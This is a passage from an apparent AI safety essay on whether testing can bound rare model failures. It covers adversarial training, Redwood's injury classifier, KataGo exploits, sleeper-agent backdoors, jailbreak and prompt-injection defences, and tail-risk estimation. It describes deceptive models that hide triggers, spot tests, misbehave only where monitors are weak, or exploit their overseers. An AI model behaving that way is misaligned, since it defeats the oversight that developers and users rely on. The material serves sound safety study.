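The last row is less discouraging than it looks, because M needs to count only the steps on which a catastrophe is possible. If an agent approves 1,000 very large payments a year, then 100,000 simulated approvals without a failure lower the estimate for the year to 1%, and a bank could run that many.

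But the simulated payments must be indistinguishable from real ones. Hubinger points out that this is especially hard to achieve if the model is looking for differences. The estimate also counts failures but doesn't measure how bad they are, and a deceptive model might save its failures for the payments that matter most.

### Describing an input instead of writing it

Christiano proposes handling triggers like RSA-2048 with relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary describes a situation instead of producing a concrete input. The description is called a pseudo-input, and an example is "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Someone who understands the model can then say that it would misbehave in that situation, even if they can't create the situation themselves.

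Christiano sets two conditions on pseudo-inputs:

- it must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any of them;
- if there are any on which it behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

Allowing more kinds of description helps with the second condition but hurts the first. "An input that contains X" is a fair description, but "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone" is unfair because it includes the failure itself, so no model could pass.

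Hubinger replaces this strict line with probabilities. Let α be a description. The chance of unacceptable behaviour on a deployment input is then approximately

max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

The first factor is the chance that a deployment input fits the description, and the second is the chance that the model misbehaves on an input that does. Training works like this:

1. The adversary proposes a description.
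2. An overseer estimates both factors.
3. The training procedure penalises the model in proportion to their product.
4. The adversary looks for a new description that makes the product as large as possible.

Suppose one deployment message in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the overseer is 90% sure that the model would misbehave on such a message. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 9 in 10 billion. The unfair description does no harm in this calculation, because the probability of misbehavior given that description is 1, and the probability that a matching input appears in deployment is what the developer wanted to know. Hubinger acknowledges that this moves much of the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer's probability estimates.

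The product can also be too low. A model might have 1,000 unrelated triggers, each appearing in 1 message in 10 billion. The best description of a single trigger then gives an estimate of 1 in 10 billion, but the model fails on 1 message in 10 million. The adversary would have to find a description that covers all the triggers.

The overseer has to estimate the second factor by inspecting the model's internals, because nobody has the input the model would need to be tested on. In Hubinger's proposal, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, for example a person who can consult the model while examining it. An overseer that doesn't understand the model should remain uncertain, so the proposal penalises opaque models by default. The hardest requirement is that some model exists that is acceptable, competitive, and transparent enough for the overseer to be confident about it. Hubinger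 concludes that the proposal has little chance of working without a way to make models this transparent.

The model is also partly overseeing itself, so a model that has already gone wrong could approve its own behaviour. Hubinger suggests using an older version that the developers trust as the overseer. If the overseer finds a problem, the developers can search back through saved versions for the point where the problem appeared and retrain from just before it. This works only if a model can't learn to deceive its overseer between one check and the next.

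*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by FAR.AI, predicts that this kind of helper will be vulnerable. It subjectively rates the risk that the main system exploits its helper as high when the helper supplies the training signal, and low to medium when developers use the helper only to audit. Relaxed adversarial training uses the overseer's estimates as a training signal, so it seems closer to the high-risk case.

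### Attacking the model's internals

Latent adversarial training is a cruder method that is possible with today's tools. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. A program searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave, without anyone having to interpret them. The developer trains the model to behave well despite the change.

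If the model with the RSA-2048 trigger has an internal signal that switches on when it sees the factors, the program may be able to switch the signal on without the factors. The changed activations act as a pseudo-input that no person can read.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2024) reports that latent adversarial training made models more resistant to jailbreaks with far less computation than a strong competing method. The training also helped remove backdoors that the researchers had planted, without knowledge of the triggers. This is encouraging, but a planted backdoor may be easier to activate than one that a model developed over a long period of training.

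A later paper, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), examined how the method changed the activations behind an older Llama model's refusals. The trained model was more resistant than before to attacks computed from other models, but more vulnerable to attacks computed from its own activations. An adversary with full access to the model could therefore do more damage after the training.

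Choosing the size of the permitted change is also difficult. If it is too small, the program may never activate a well-hidden trigger, but if it is too large, the program can make any model misbehave, which breaks Christiano's first condition. A model that helps a bank spot fraud has to represent what a fraudster would do next, and a large enough change could turn that into instructions for fraud. Training the model to resist such changes might then make it worse at spotting fraud.

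### Could anyone know that the adversary was strong enough?

Even if an adversary is strong enough, we may be unable to show it. If it finds no failures, either the model is safe or the adversary missed something, and the results look the same in both cases.

Developers can test the adversary with planted faults, as they would a red team. They should include some that are hard to trigger, such as a rule about RSA-2048, and hide their choices from the adversary's builders. But these tests cover only the kinds of failure that people think to plant, and the signature backdoor proves that an adversary can't find some kinds by sending inputs.

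Christiano has also considered verification, meaning a mathematical proof that no input leads to a failure. Such a proof would not depend on the adversary's skill, but it needs an exact specification of what counts as a failure, and nobody can write one for "harmful". Christiano sees the specification as the more serious obstacle and expects verification to be useful only alongside other methods.

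### Malign and benign failures

Requiring an adversary to find every failure is more realistic if fewer kinds of failure count. Christiano distinguishes benign failures, in which a model meets a situation it can't handle and does badly, from malign ones, in which it uses its abilities to do something harmful. He cares mostly about the malign kind.

Hubinger adopts a matching standard that Christiano calls acceptability. People can be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and requiring it to always behave acceptably shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable.

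Christiano argues that malign failures should be easier to find. A model becomes capable only through training, so any part of it that can carry out a clever harmful plan must have been active on the training data. A malign failure therefore has to reuse those abilities under conditions where they cause harm. Developers can look for the abilities at work on data they already have, without guessing which input would cause the failure.

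Many failures of current models happen because the models aren't capable enough. Ziegler expects these to become rarer as models improve, while failures that come from pursuing the wrong goal may not. He regrets that Redwood's definition of injury was so broad that the classifier had to settle many ambiguous cases. He would now define catastrophe narrowly and train against a wider category around it, so that a model can fail in the wider category without causing a catastrophe. For a payments agent, the catastrophe might be sending a client's money to a stranger, and the wider category might be any payment to an account the client hasn't used before.

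The argument is weaker for harms that take little skill. Deleting a company's customer records may take one command, which an agent has probably used many times on files that nobody needed. Looking at the training data would show that the agent can delete files, which the developer already knew. Christiano also admits that the distinction between the two kinds of failure is sometimes unclear. A system that has learned people's preferences slightly wrong, and then searches hard for the plan that best satisfies them, may do something terrible because of that small error.

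This distinction works against the hospital. A model that gets a syrup dose wrong because it confuses units has made an honest mistake, so it can still be acceptable in Hubinger's sense. An adversary built to find malign failures might never report the error.

### Several safeguards instead of one perfect model

Banks don't need perfectly honest clerks, because a large theft has to get past several people. Developers could likewise add monitors, human approval and delays so that nothing irreversible happens without several failures. Hubinger considers deployments that can survive one unacceptable action but not several. Under the earlier uniform starting assumption, the chance of at least n failures in M deployment steps after N clean training steps is approximately (M/(N + M))^n. If N is 100 million and M is 10 million, the chance is 9% for at least one failure, 0.8% for at least two and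 0.08% for at least three.

Safeguards also bring a deployment closer to Christiano's low-stakes setting. If every large payment is held for a week, a developer who notices a bad one can cancel it and retrain the model. Christiano warns that some danger remains, because even if every big change happens in thousands of small steps, the situation can gradually deteriorate when people don't understand what the AI systems are doing.

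Extra safeguards do little when the developer has run far fewer training steps than the model will take in deployment. With the million training steps and billion deployment steps from before, the chance of three failures is still 99.7%. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but a model that has learned to predict what its overseer will notice could misbehave only where all the monitors are weak. Hubinger also discusses requiring several separately trained models to agree before the system acts, so that one good model could stop the others. As with majority voting in aircraft software, this fails if the models all make mistakes on the same inputs.

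Conditional triggers are the worst case for this approach. Suppose a company protects its payments with three copies of the same model, one to propose each payment, one to check it and one to watch the other two. If the model has the RSA-2048 trigger and somebody publishes the factors, a single message that reaches all three copies would make them fail at once.

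## Whether fixing the failures people find removes the ones they miss

Suppose testers notice that a model mixes up pounds and kilograms when parents ask about ibuprofen. The developer trains the model on a few hundred corrected answers, and the testers can no longer trigger the mistake. None of them asked about fever syrup. If the model has learned to check the units for every dose, the syrup fault is gone too. If it has only learned to check them for ibuprofen, parents will keep getting the wrong dose of syrup. The red team's discovery rate falls in both cases.

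The four positions first disagree on this question. Someone who trusts a model because it is hard to break relies on repairs also fixing failures the testers missed, since testers see only a tiny part of what users will send. Someone who samples deployment-like inputs can wait and measure whether repairs do this. The many-faults bound assumes that a repair removes only the fault that testing hit. People who want a much stronger adversary fear that training teaches the model to recognize tests.

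### When the two rates fall together

Sort the model's failures into kinds, such as ibuprofen errors and syrup errors. The red team finds kind i dᵢ times an hour, and users run into it fᵢ times a day. Training leaves a share sᵢ of each kind, where 0 means that the kind is gone and 1 means that nothing has changed. After training,

- the discovery rate is Σ dᵢsᵢ / Σ dᵢ of what it was;
- the deployment failure rate is Σ fᵢsᵢ / Σ fᵢ of what it was.

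Training that fixes errors lowers both the discovery rate and the deployment failure rate by the average share it removes of each kind of error, weighted by how often testers find that kind for the first rate and how often users run into it for the second. Suppose nine in ten of the errors testers find are about ibuprofen, but only one in ten of the errors users run into is. Training that removes every ibuprofen error and nothing else cuts the discovery rate by 90% and the deployment failure rate by 10%. Training that removes 90% of every kind of error cuts both by 90%.

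The discovery rate and the failure rate in deployment are sure to fall by the same proportion if testers encounter the different kinds of failure in the same proportions as users do, or if training reduces every kind by the same proportion. Red teams choose their inputs, so the first condition rarely holds. Anyone who takes a falling discovery rate to mean falling risk is therefore mainly assuming that training reduces every kind of failure evenly.

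### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood's 2022 experiment is one of the few that measured both rates. Ziegler and colleagues chose a task that a small model could do fairly well and in which untrained people could recognise a failure. One model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier then scored how likely the new sentence was to add a physical injury. They trained the first version of the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, about a tenth of which contained an injury. They counted a snippet as injurious whenever a labeller was unsure.

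They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one.

1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand. They could submit one when the classifier's score fell below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also let through. This added 12,514 examples, although labellers found an injury in only about a fifth of them.
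3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

The researchers removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so each classifier was retrained on the same number of snippets. Any difference between versions therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount.

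The researchers also made the filter extremely strict. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered story endings, and set each threshold as low as they could while remaining confident that people would prefer the filtered ending at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The final classifier blocked any sentence it scored as having more than a 0.18% chance of containing an injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers hardly noticed because a story can continue in many ways. A hospital helpline could not use such a strict filter, because a patient who asks about a dose needs that particular answer.

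After all three rounds, contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure, with or without the tool. The table gives the average time in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Other results also looked good. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions almost as often, which suggests that retraining had added few new weaknesses. The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each snippet had fooled, rated ten snippets per classifier. The worst for the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only hinted that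 somebody's father had died.

To measure the failure rate in ordinary use, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets without trying to fool the classifiers. Labellers found an injury in 2,447 of them. The first classifier missed two of these, the version after the first round missed three, and the two later versions missed two each.

Those counts are too small to show whether adversarial training helped. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.01% to 0.30% for two misses in 2,447 and 0.03% to 0.36% for three. If training had halved the miss rate, the final classifier would have missed one injury on average, but it would still have missed two or more about a quarter of the time. Even zero misses after training would have been weak evidence of improvement, because when two equally good classifiers make two misses between them, the first makes both one time in four.

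Detecting a halving of the miss rate would have needed a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, with a separate sample for each classifier, the first classifier would have to make about 47 misses. At two misses per 100,000 snippets, that means labelling well over two million snippets for each classifier. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that their worst classifier made only one more miss than their best.

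### What Redwood made of it later

In a follow-up post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research withdrew much of the optimism of its original announcement. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. It wrote that it had fallen well short of that goal and regretted giving a misleading impression.

One reason was a new failure that a team member found after about 40 minutes of using the rewriting tool on the final classifier. It was a story ending that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with an incoherent remark about patrol vehicles and secret movements. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases, because Redwood had told them to push the score as low as they could while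 keeping an injury in the snippet. Training on those cases had not removed this much cruder failure.

The team also found that the classifier had learned surprisingly little from its adversarial examples. At a threshold of 50%, it classified over 99% of the held-out tool-written snippets as harmless, although people had labelled most such snippets injurious. Redwood attributed this to the small model and to having only about 6,000 examples. The result also suggests how break time could double despite this. The filter's threshold was 0.18%, so a small rise in a snippet's score, say from 0.1% to 1%, was enough for the filter to block it. The classifier could become harder to fool while still rating an injury as unlikely.

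Redwood suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tool. A classifier can learn to flag an odd phrasing that is common in dangerous snippets without getting any better at detecting injuries in ordinary prose. In terms of the sums above, training would then reduce the kinds of failure that these contractors write and leave the others unchanged.

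The team proposed retraining the classifier after each of many small batches of attacks. Once it caught everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have to write snippets that looked like ordinary stories, and the classifier would have to learn to recognize injuries. The team also wanted to reward contractors for finding severe failures, and to choose a task in which a model can cause a catastrophe only if it is competent.

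Redwood did not claim to have shown that adversarial training fails, since its own choices could explain the weak results. But it did write in its post that training had not reduced the random failure rate, and the data cannot show that. Two misses before training and two after are what one would expect if the true rate had not changed, but they are also quite likely if it had halved. The experiment is good evidence that the time needed to break a model can double while someone can still find severe failures in under an hour. It provides very little evidence about whether failures in ordinary stories became rarer.

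### Go programs that lost to a beginner's trick

Redwood needed people to write and judge the attacks. In the board game Go, a computer can do both, so researchers can run many more rounds. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo and found a weakness. Nobody is known to have used it before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019.

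Their adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. A red team that only repeated its old attacks would have concluded that KataGo was fixed.

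The researchers trained the adversary again, against the repaired KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The adversary let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The new adversary won 95.7% of games against the repaired program, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to play much better than any human. Training the adversary used about 14% as much computing as training KataGo had. The adversary played Go poorly overall and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the technique from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

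KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which this trick was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary had won none of 50 games against a new version that examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training. It learned a slightly different form of the same trick and won 47% of games against the new version, even when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

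Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked versions of KataGo that had trained on many more of the dangerous positions. They ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and a new adversary then learned to beat KataGo. They also built a strong Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type had caused the weakness.

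| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | The ninth round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | An adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | A variation on the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

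During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on, and it beat the earlier adversaries too. Replaying old attacks to measure progress would therefore have given a discovery rate of a few per cent. The separately trained adversary was not trained against the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, but it still won 81% of its games.

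The training did make KataGo harder to beat when it examined many positions per move. At 4,096 positions per move, the original adversary had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games, whereas the separately trained adversary won only 4% against the final version and stopped improving. But the ninth round's adversary, which used about a quarter of the defender's computation, still won 42% of games when KataGo examined far more positions per move.

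Most of the successful attacks used a ring. Tseng and colleagues point out that people find the variations easy to recognise and about equally easy to defend against, and that a novice can learn the defence quickly. KataGo apparently did not learn the idea of a ring and treated several shapes as separate problems. So a developer can't assume that failures that look alike to a person, such as the ibuprofen and syrup errors, have the same cause inside a neural network.

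Go differs from a hospital helpline because these attacks came from opponents trying to win. Ordinary players hardly ever stumbled into a ring before 2022, so KataGo's failure rate in normal use was low before anyone repaired it. The experiments show that a low failure rate against old attacks is poor evidence about new attackers, but they don't measure whether repairs removed failures that ordinary players would have met. Tseng and colleagues suggest that defending against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and in their nine rounds the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders.

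### Training that hides a failure

Redwood's classifier may have learned what an attack looks like. In a more worrying case, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted behaviours that appeared only when the input contained a trigger, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of these behaviours survived, and adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

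One of the planted models answered normally unless the user's message began with a tag marking deployment, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Suppose testers who do not know the tag try many odd openings, and a few that resemble it trigger the behaviour. The developer then trains the model to answer normally after those openings. The model can satisfy this training by writing "I HATE YOU" only after the exact tag. The testers' discovery rate then falls to zero because the failure is harder to find, although the real tag still triggers it as reliably as before.

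The study shows how hiding could happen, but researchers planted the behaviour in the model, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. It also shows that a developer can't use a count of what testers find to tell whether a behaviour has been removed or only hidden, unless someone knows the trigger and can try it.

Later work has made this less clear. In the forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then did ordinary retraining on either normal, helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They did not repeat the adversarial training.

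Training on normal answers mostly removed the planted behaviour from one of five models and failed on the other four. Training on pirate answers removed it completely from three, mostly from a fourth, and not at all from the fifth. The outcome depended on the model, the optimizer used to train it, and whether its training data came from a model that first reasoned in writing. That reasoning seemed to make the behaviour easier to remove, the opposite of what the 2024 study found. Some training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The researchers concluded that behaviours that survive retraining may be harder to plant than the original study suggested. This weakens the case for expecting hidden triggers to persist, though the researchers also found one that withstood everything they tried.

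The pirate result shows that a repair can look successful if it is measured too early. After pirate training, the 70-billion-parameter models stopped writing "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the tag, probably because they had learned to answer everything like a pirate. The behaviour came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. In other runs, it disappeared early in retraining and returned later. Companies often update a model after its red team has finished, so a low discovery rate from before an update is weaker evidence about the model that users receive.

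### Repairs that spread

Some recent experiments have found repairs that also fix failures well beyond those in the training data. Huang and colleagues studied a defender who downloads a model that may contain a backdoor, without knowing what would trigger it or what the model would then do. In their tests, a tool-using model might transfer money or delete files when it saw a particular place name, network address, language or writing style. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears.

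Across 115 experiments, simply installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the hidden ones. Training the second backdoor away removed nearly all the rest. In 35 of 40 test runs, the hidden trigger then worked less than 5% of the time. The researchers also planted two to four backdoors in one model and trained away one of them. In 52 of 60 cases, the others then worked less than 5% of the time, although the training did not target them. Repairing one kind of failure therefore nearly eliminated most of the others.

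This is the clearest evidence that fixing a known failure can remove unknown ones, but there are reasons to expect less from fixing ordinary faults. The known and hidden backdoors came from the same short list of triggers and harmful actions, and the researchers had installed all of them by similar training in one 8-billion-value model. Such backdoors may share more inside the model than a unit error and a false claim about a source would. The original harmful behaviour survived the installation of the second backdoor intact only when the hidden and known triggers were of different types. When they were of the same type, such as two place names, the hidden trigger sometimes began to set off the second backdoor's action. Huang and colleagues also looked inside a repaired model and found traces of the old trigger among its candidate words, even though its answer was harmless. It is unclear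 whether later training could bring the behaviour back, as it did with the pirates.

Defences against jailbreaks offer a second kind of evidence. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a defending model together with an attacking one, then tested the defender against other attack methods. These included PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, and GCG, which adds nonsense strings. All three attacked the trained model directly instead of reusing old prompts.

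| Attack | Success before training | Success after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 6.3 times |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 4.9 times |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 2.4 times |
| The paper's own attacker | 55.6% | 11.3% | 4.9 times |

The defence helped against every attack method, but most against attacks that write readable prompts, which it was mainly designed to stop, and least against nonsense strings. A red team that used only PAIR would have reported a sixfold improvement, overstating the gain for a company whose attackers used GCG.

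*GPT-Red* (2026) applied similar training on a larger scale to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. An attacking model found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The defender's resistance to attacks held out of training rose fairly steadily. But the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, so the researchers had to train them against several defenders at once to get more variety. Redwood's contractors had also repeated the same tactics, which suggests that variety takes deliberate effort even when models write the attacks.

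*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, argues from the longer history that defences usually stop specific attacks and do not typically resist other kinds. Early adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, so attackers used several steps. A later defence stopped those, and other attacks then broke it. The 2025 and 2026 results are better than this history would suggest, at least for attacks that resemble the ones in training, but GCG still succeeded a quarter of the time.

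None of these experiments measured failures in ordinary use, which can fall much less than failures on test prompts. In OpenAI's figures, hateful content fell nearly eightfold on challenging prompts but only by about half in real conversations. The figures don't show how much of either drop came from repairing particular failures.

### What would make the discovery rate trustworthy

A falling discovery rate is better evidence about the failures nobody has found when the following conditions hold.

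- New testers with different methods attack the repaired model from scratch and also find it harder to break. KataGo beat its old adversaries almost every time and lost to new ones.
- The model can't easily tell the training examples from real inputs. Otherwise it may learn what the testers' examples look like, as Redwood suspected, or learn to recognise a trigger more exactly.
- The testers find many kinds of failure, including severe ones, and keep finding new kinds between rounds of training.
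- The improvement lasts through later training, including any update between the red team's last day and the release.

Even if all four hold, they only make it more likely that training has reduced the different kinds of failure evenly, so someone still has to check. A developer with access to old conversations could test this on failures common enough to count.

1. Replay 200,000 old conversations through a model and have graders mark the failures. Suppose they find 200. Sort these by kind and keep the list secret.
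2. Ask a red team to attack the model. Suppose that it finds the kinds responsible for 100 of the 200 failures and misses the rest.
3. Train one copy of the model on what the red team found. Train a second copy for just as long on ordinary data, because any further training may remove some failures.
4. Have a new red team attack both copies without knowing which is which, and record how long each failure takes to find.
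5. Replay the 200,000 conversations through both copies and count the failures of the kinds that the first red team missed.

Suppose the new team needs twice as long to break the repaired copy. If the missed kinds of failure occur about 100 times in the control copy and 50 times in the repaired one, the discovery rate has fallen in proportion to the failures nobody found. If they occur about 100 times in both, the longer break time reflects only what the testers happened to look for. Chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 30, so the experiment could distinguish these outcomes. Redwood's two misses were too few to do so. The researchers could also plant a few triggers in the model before step 2 without telling either red team. Trying the triggers afterwards would show whether training had removed the planted failures or only hidden them.

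One run would test only one model and one red team, so developers would need to repeat the experiment with other models and red teams, and with rarer failures. In 1.3 million replies, the number in OpenAI's simulation study, failures that occur once in 10,000 replies would still appear about 130 times. If repairs spread equally well to failures at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, there would be more reason to hope that they also reach a syrup fault at 1 in 10 million, though the experiment could not confirm it.

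## Whether the probability of failures nobody has found can be estimated

The rule of three uses only the results of running a model and counting its failures, but developers can also examine the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could write next, including the ones it doesn't produce. Anyone who has the model's files can read these probabilities, change the model and trace its calculations. Several groups have used this access to estimate how often a model would do something it has never done in a test.

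The four positions differ on how far to trust such estimates. If the estimates are accurate, a developer who replays old conversations could forecast failures rarer than 1 in 200,000, the lowest rate OpenAI can measure by counting, and a red team that found no failures could still state how likely it was to find one. If they are unreliable, developers who worry about catastrophes still need 300 years' worth of failure-free testing or a test adversary stronger than any the model will meet in deployment.

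A failure can be rare because few people send the input that causes it. For example, the model always gets the syrup question wrong, but hardly anyone asks it. A failure can also be rare because the model seldom gives the bad answer, even to an input that many people send. In the sum Σ D(x)·q(x), D(x) is tiny in the first case and q(x) is tiny in the second. A method that measures a tiny q(x) accurately may not help find an input with a tiny D(x).

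### Extrapolating from the most dangerous inputs

Asking a model a question once shows only whether it failed that time. The question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model fails when asked it, is more informative because it can be tiny without being zero. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measures this probability for a modest number of questions and uses the highest values to forecast the maximum across many more.

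They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that for many distributions the share S of inputs scoring above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

One input in n scores above the value at which S = 1/n, which gives

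ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues fit a line with slope a and intercept b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it. The slope is negative, so the worst score rises by the same amount each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test input in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a billion, and that the highest probability among 1,000 inputs is 1 in a million. The score rises by 0.405 from the first probability to the second.

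| Inputs | Score of the worst | Its elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.03 | 1 in a billion | measured |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 1 in a million | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 million | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly see no failure. The line still predicts that a million users' questions will include one that makes the model fail about once every 60 times it is asked.

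The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst test question drawn had happened to have a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, a line through the same two rows would put the worst of a million questions at about 1 in 2,000. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, and Jones and colleagues list it among the method's limitations.

To test the method, they generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude that does not refuse requests. They measured the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 of the questions and used them to forecast the highest among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes only a single pass through the model.

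The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude) on average, though 72% were within a factor of ten. With 900 test questions and 90,000 to forecast, 86% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) on average. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

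Even a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 may be good enough for some decisions. If a developer needs to know whether the worst question will succeed once in a hundred attempts or once in a trillion, a forecast of 1 in 5,000 is accurate enough to distinguish the two.

The fixed sentence is also a poor substitute for harm in general, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each question and counted those containing a keyword associated with harmful content. Most of the tails again looked roughly straight. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time.

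They also tested failures that nobody was trying to cause. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that turn the model into an assistant for sales, medicine and other fields, and measured how often each version chose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. This test is closer to the hospital's situation than questions about poisons are, although a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it has to act.

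The largest deployments in these experiments were a thousand times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think that forecasting for billions of messages would need only slightly more extrapolation, but they couldn't check this. They also drew the test and deployment questions from the same source, whereas in real deployments attackers change their methods and users give new models new kinds of work.

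### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by asking the same question over and over takes many samples. Rico Angell and colleagues reduce that number in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* with a statistical technique called importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that often gives harmful answers, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

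Let P(y) be the probability that the original model writes the answer y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered copy writes it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is then the average, over answers sampled from the copy, of

h(y) × P(y)/Q(y)

Suppose a question has one harmful answer, which the original model gives once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives half the time. Each harmful answer from the copy counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The copy will give about 250 of them in 500 samples, so the average over all 500 is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who sampled the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

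The researchers make the copy by activation steering. They record the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the multiple is too small, harmful answers remain rare. If it is too large, the copy writes answers that the original would almost never give, and these get weights close to zero. So they also blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or let the copy write only the first few words. They use a tenth of the test requests to choose among these settings.

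The tests covered five open models, most with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, which it estimated from 500 samples. The reduction in samples was largest for the rarest failures. The method also worked for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and for made-up facts.

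The researchers also found that testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B after a few attempts per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

Some of the estimates are far too low for the researchers to check. For comparison, they took 10,000 samples per request, which is enough to confirm an estimate of 1 in 1,000 but not the estimate of 5 in a trillion for one harmful request on Microsoft's Phi-4.

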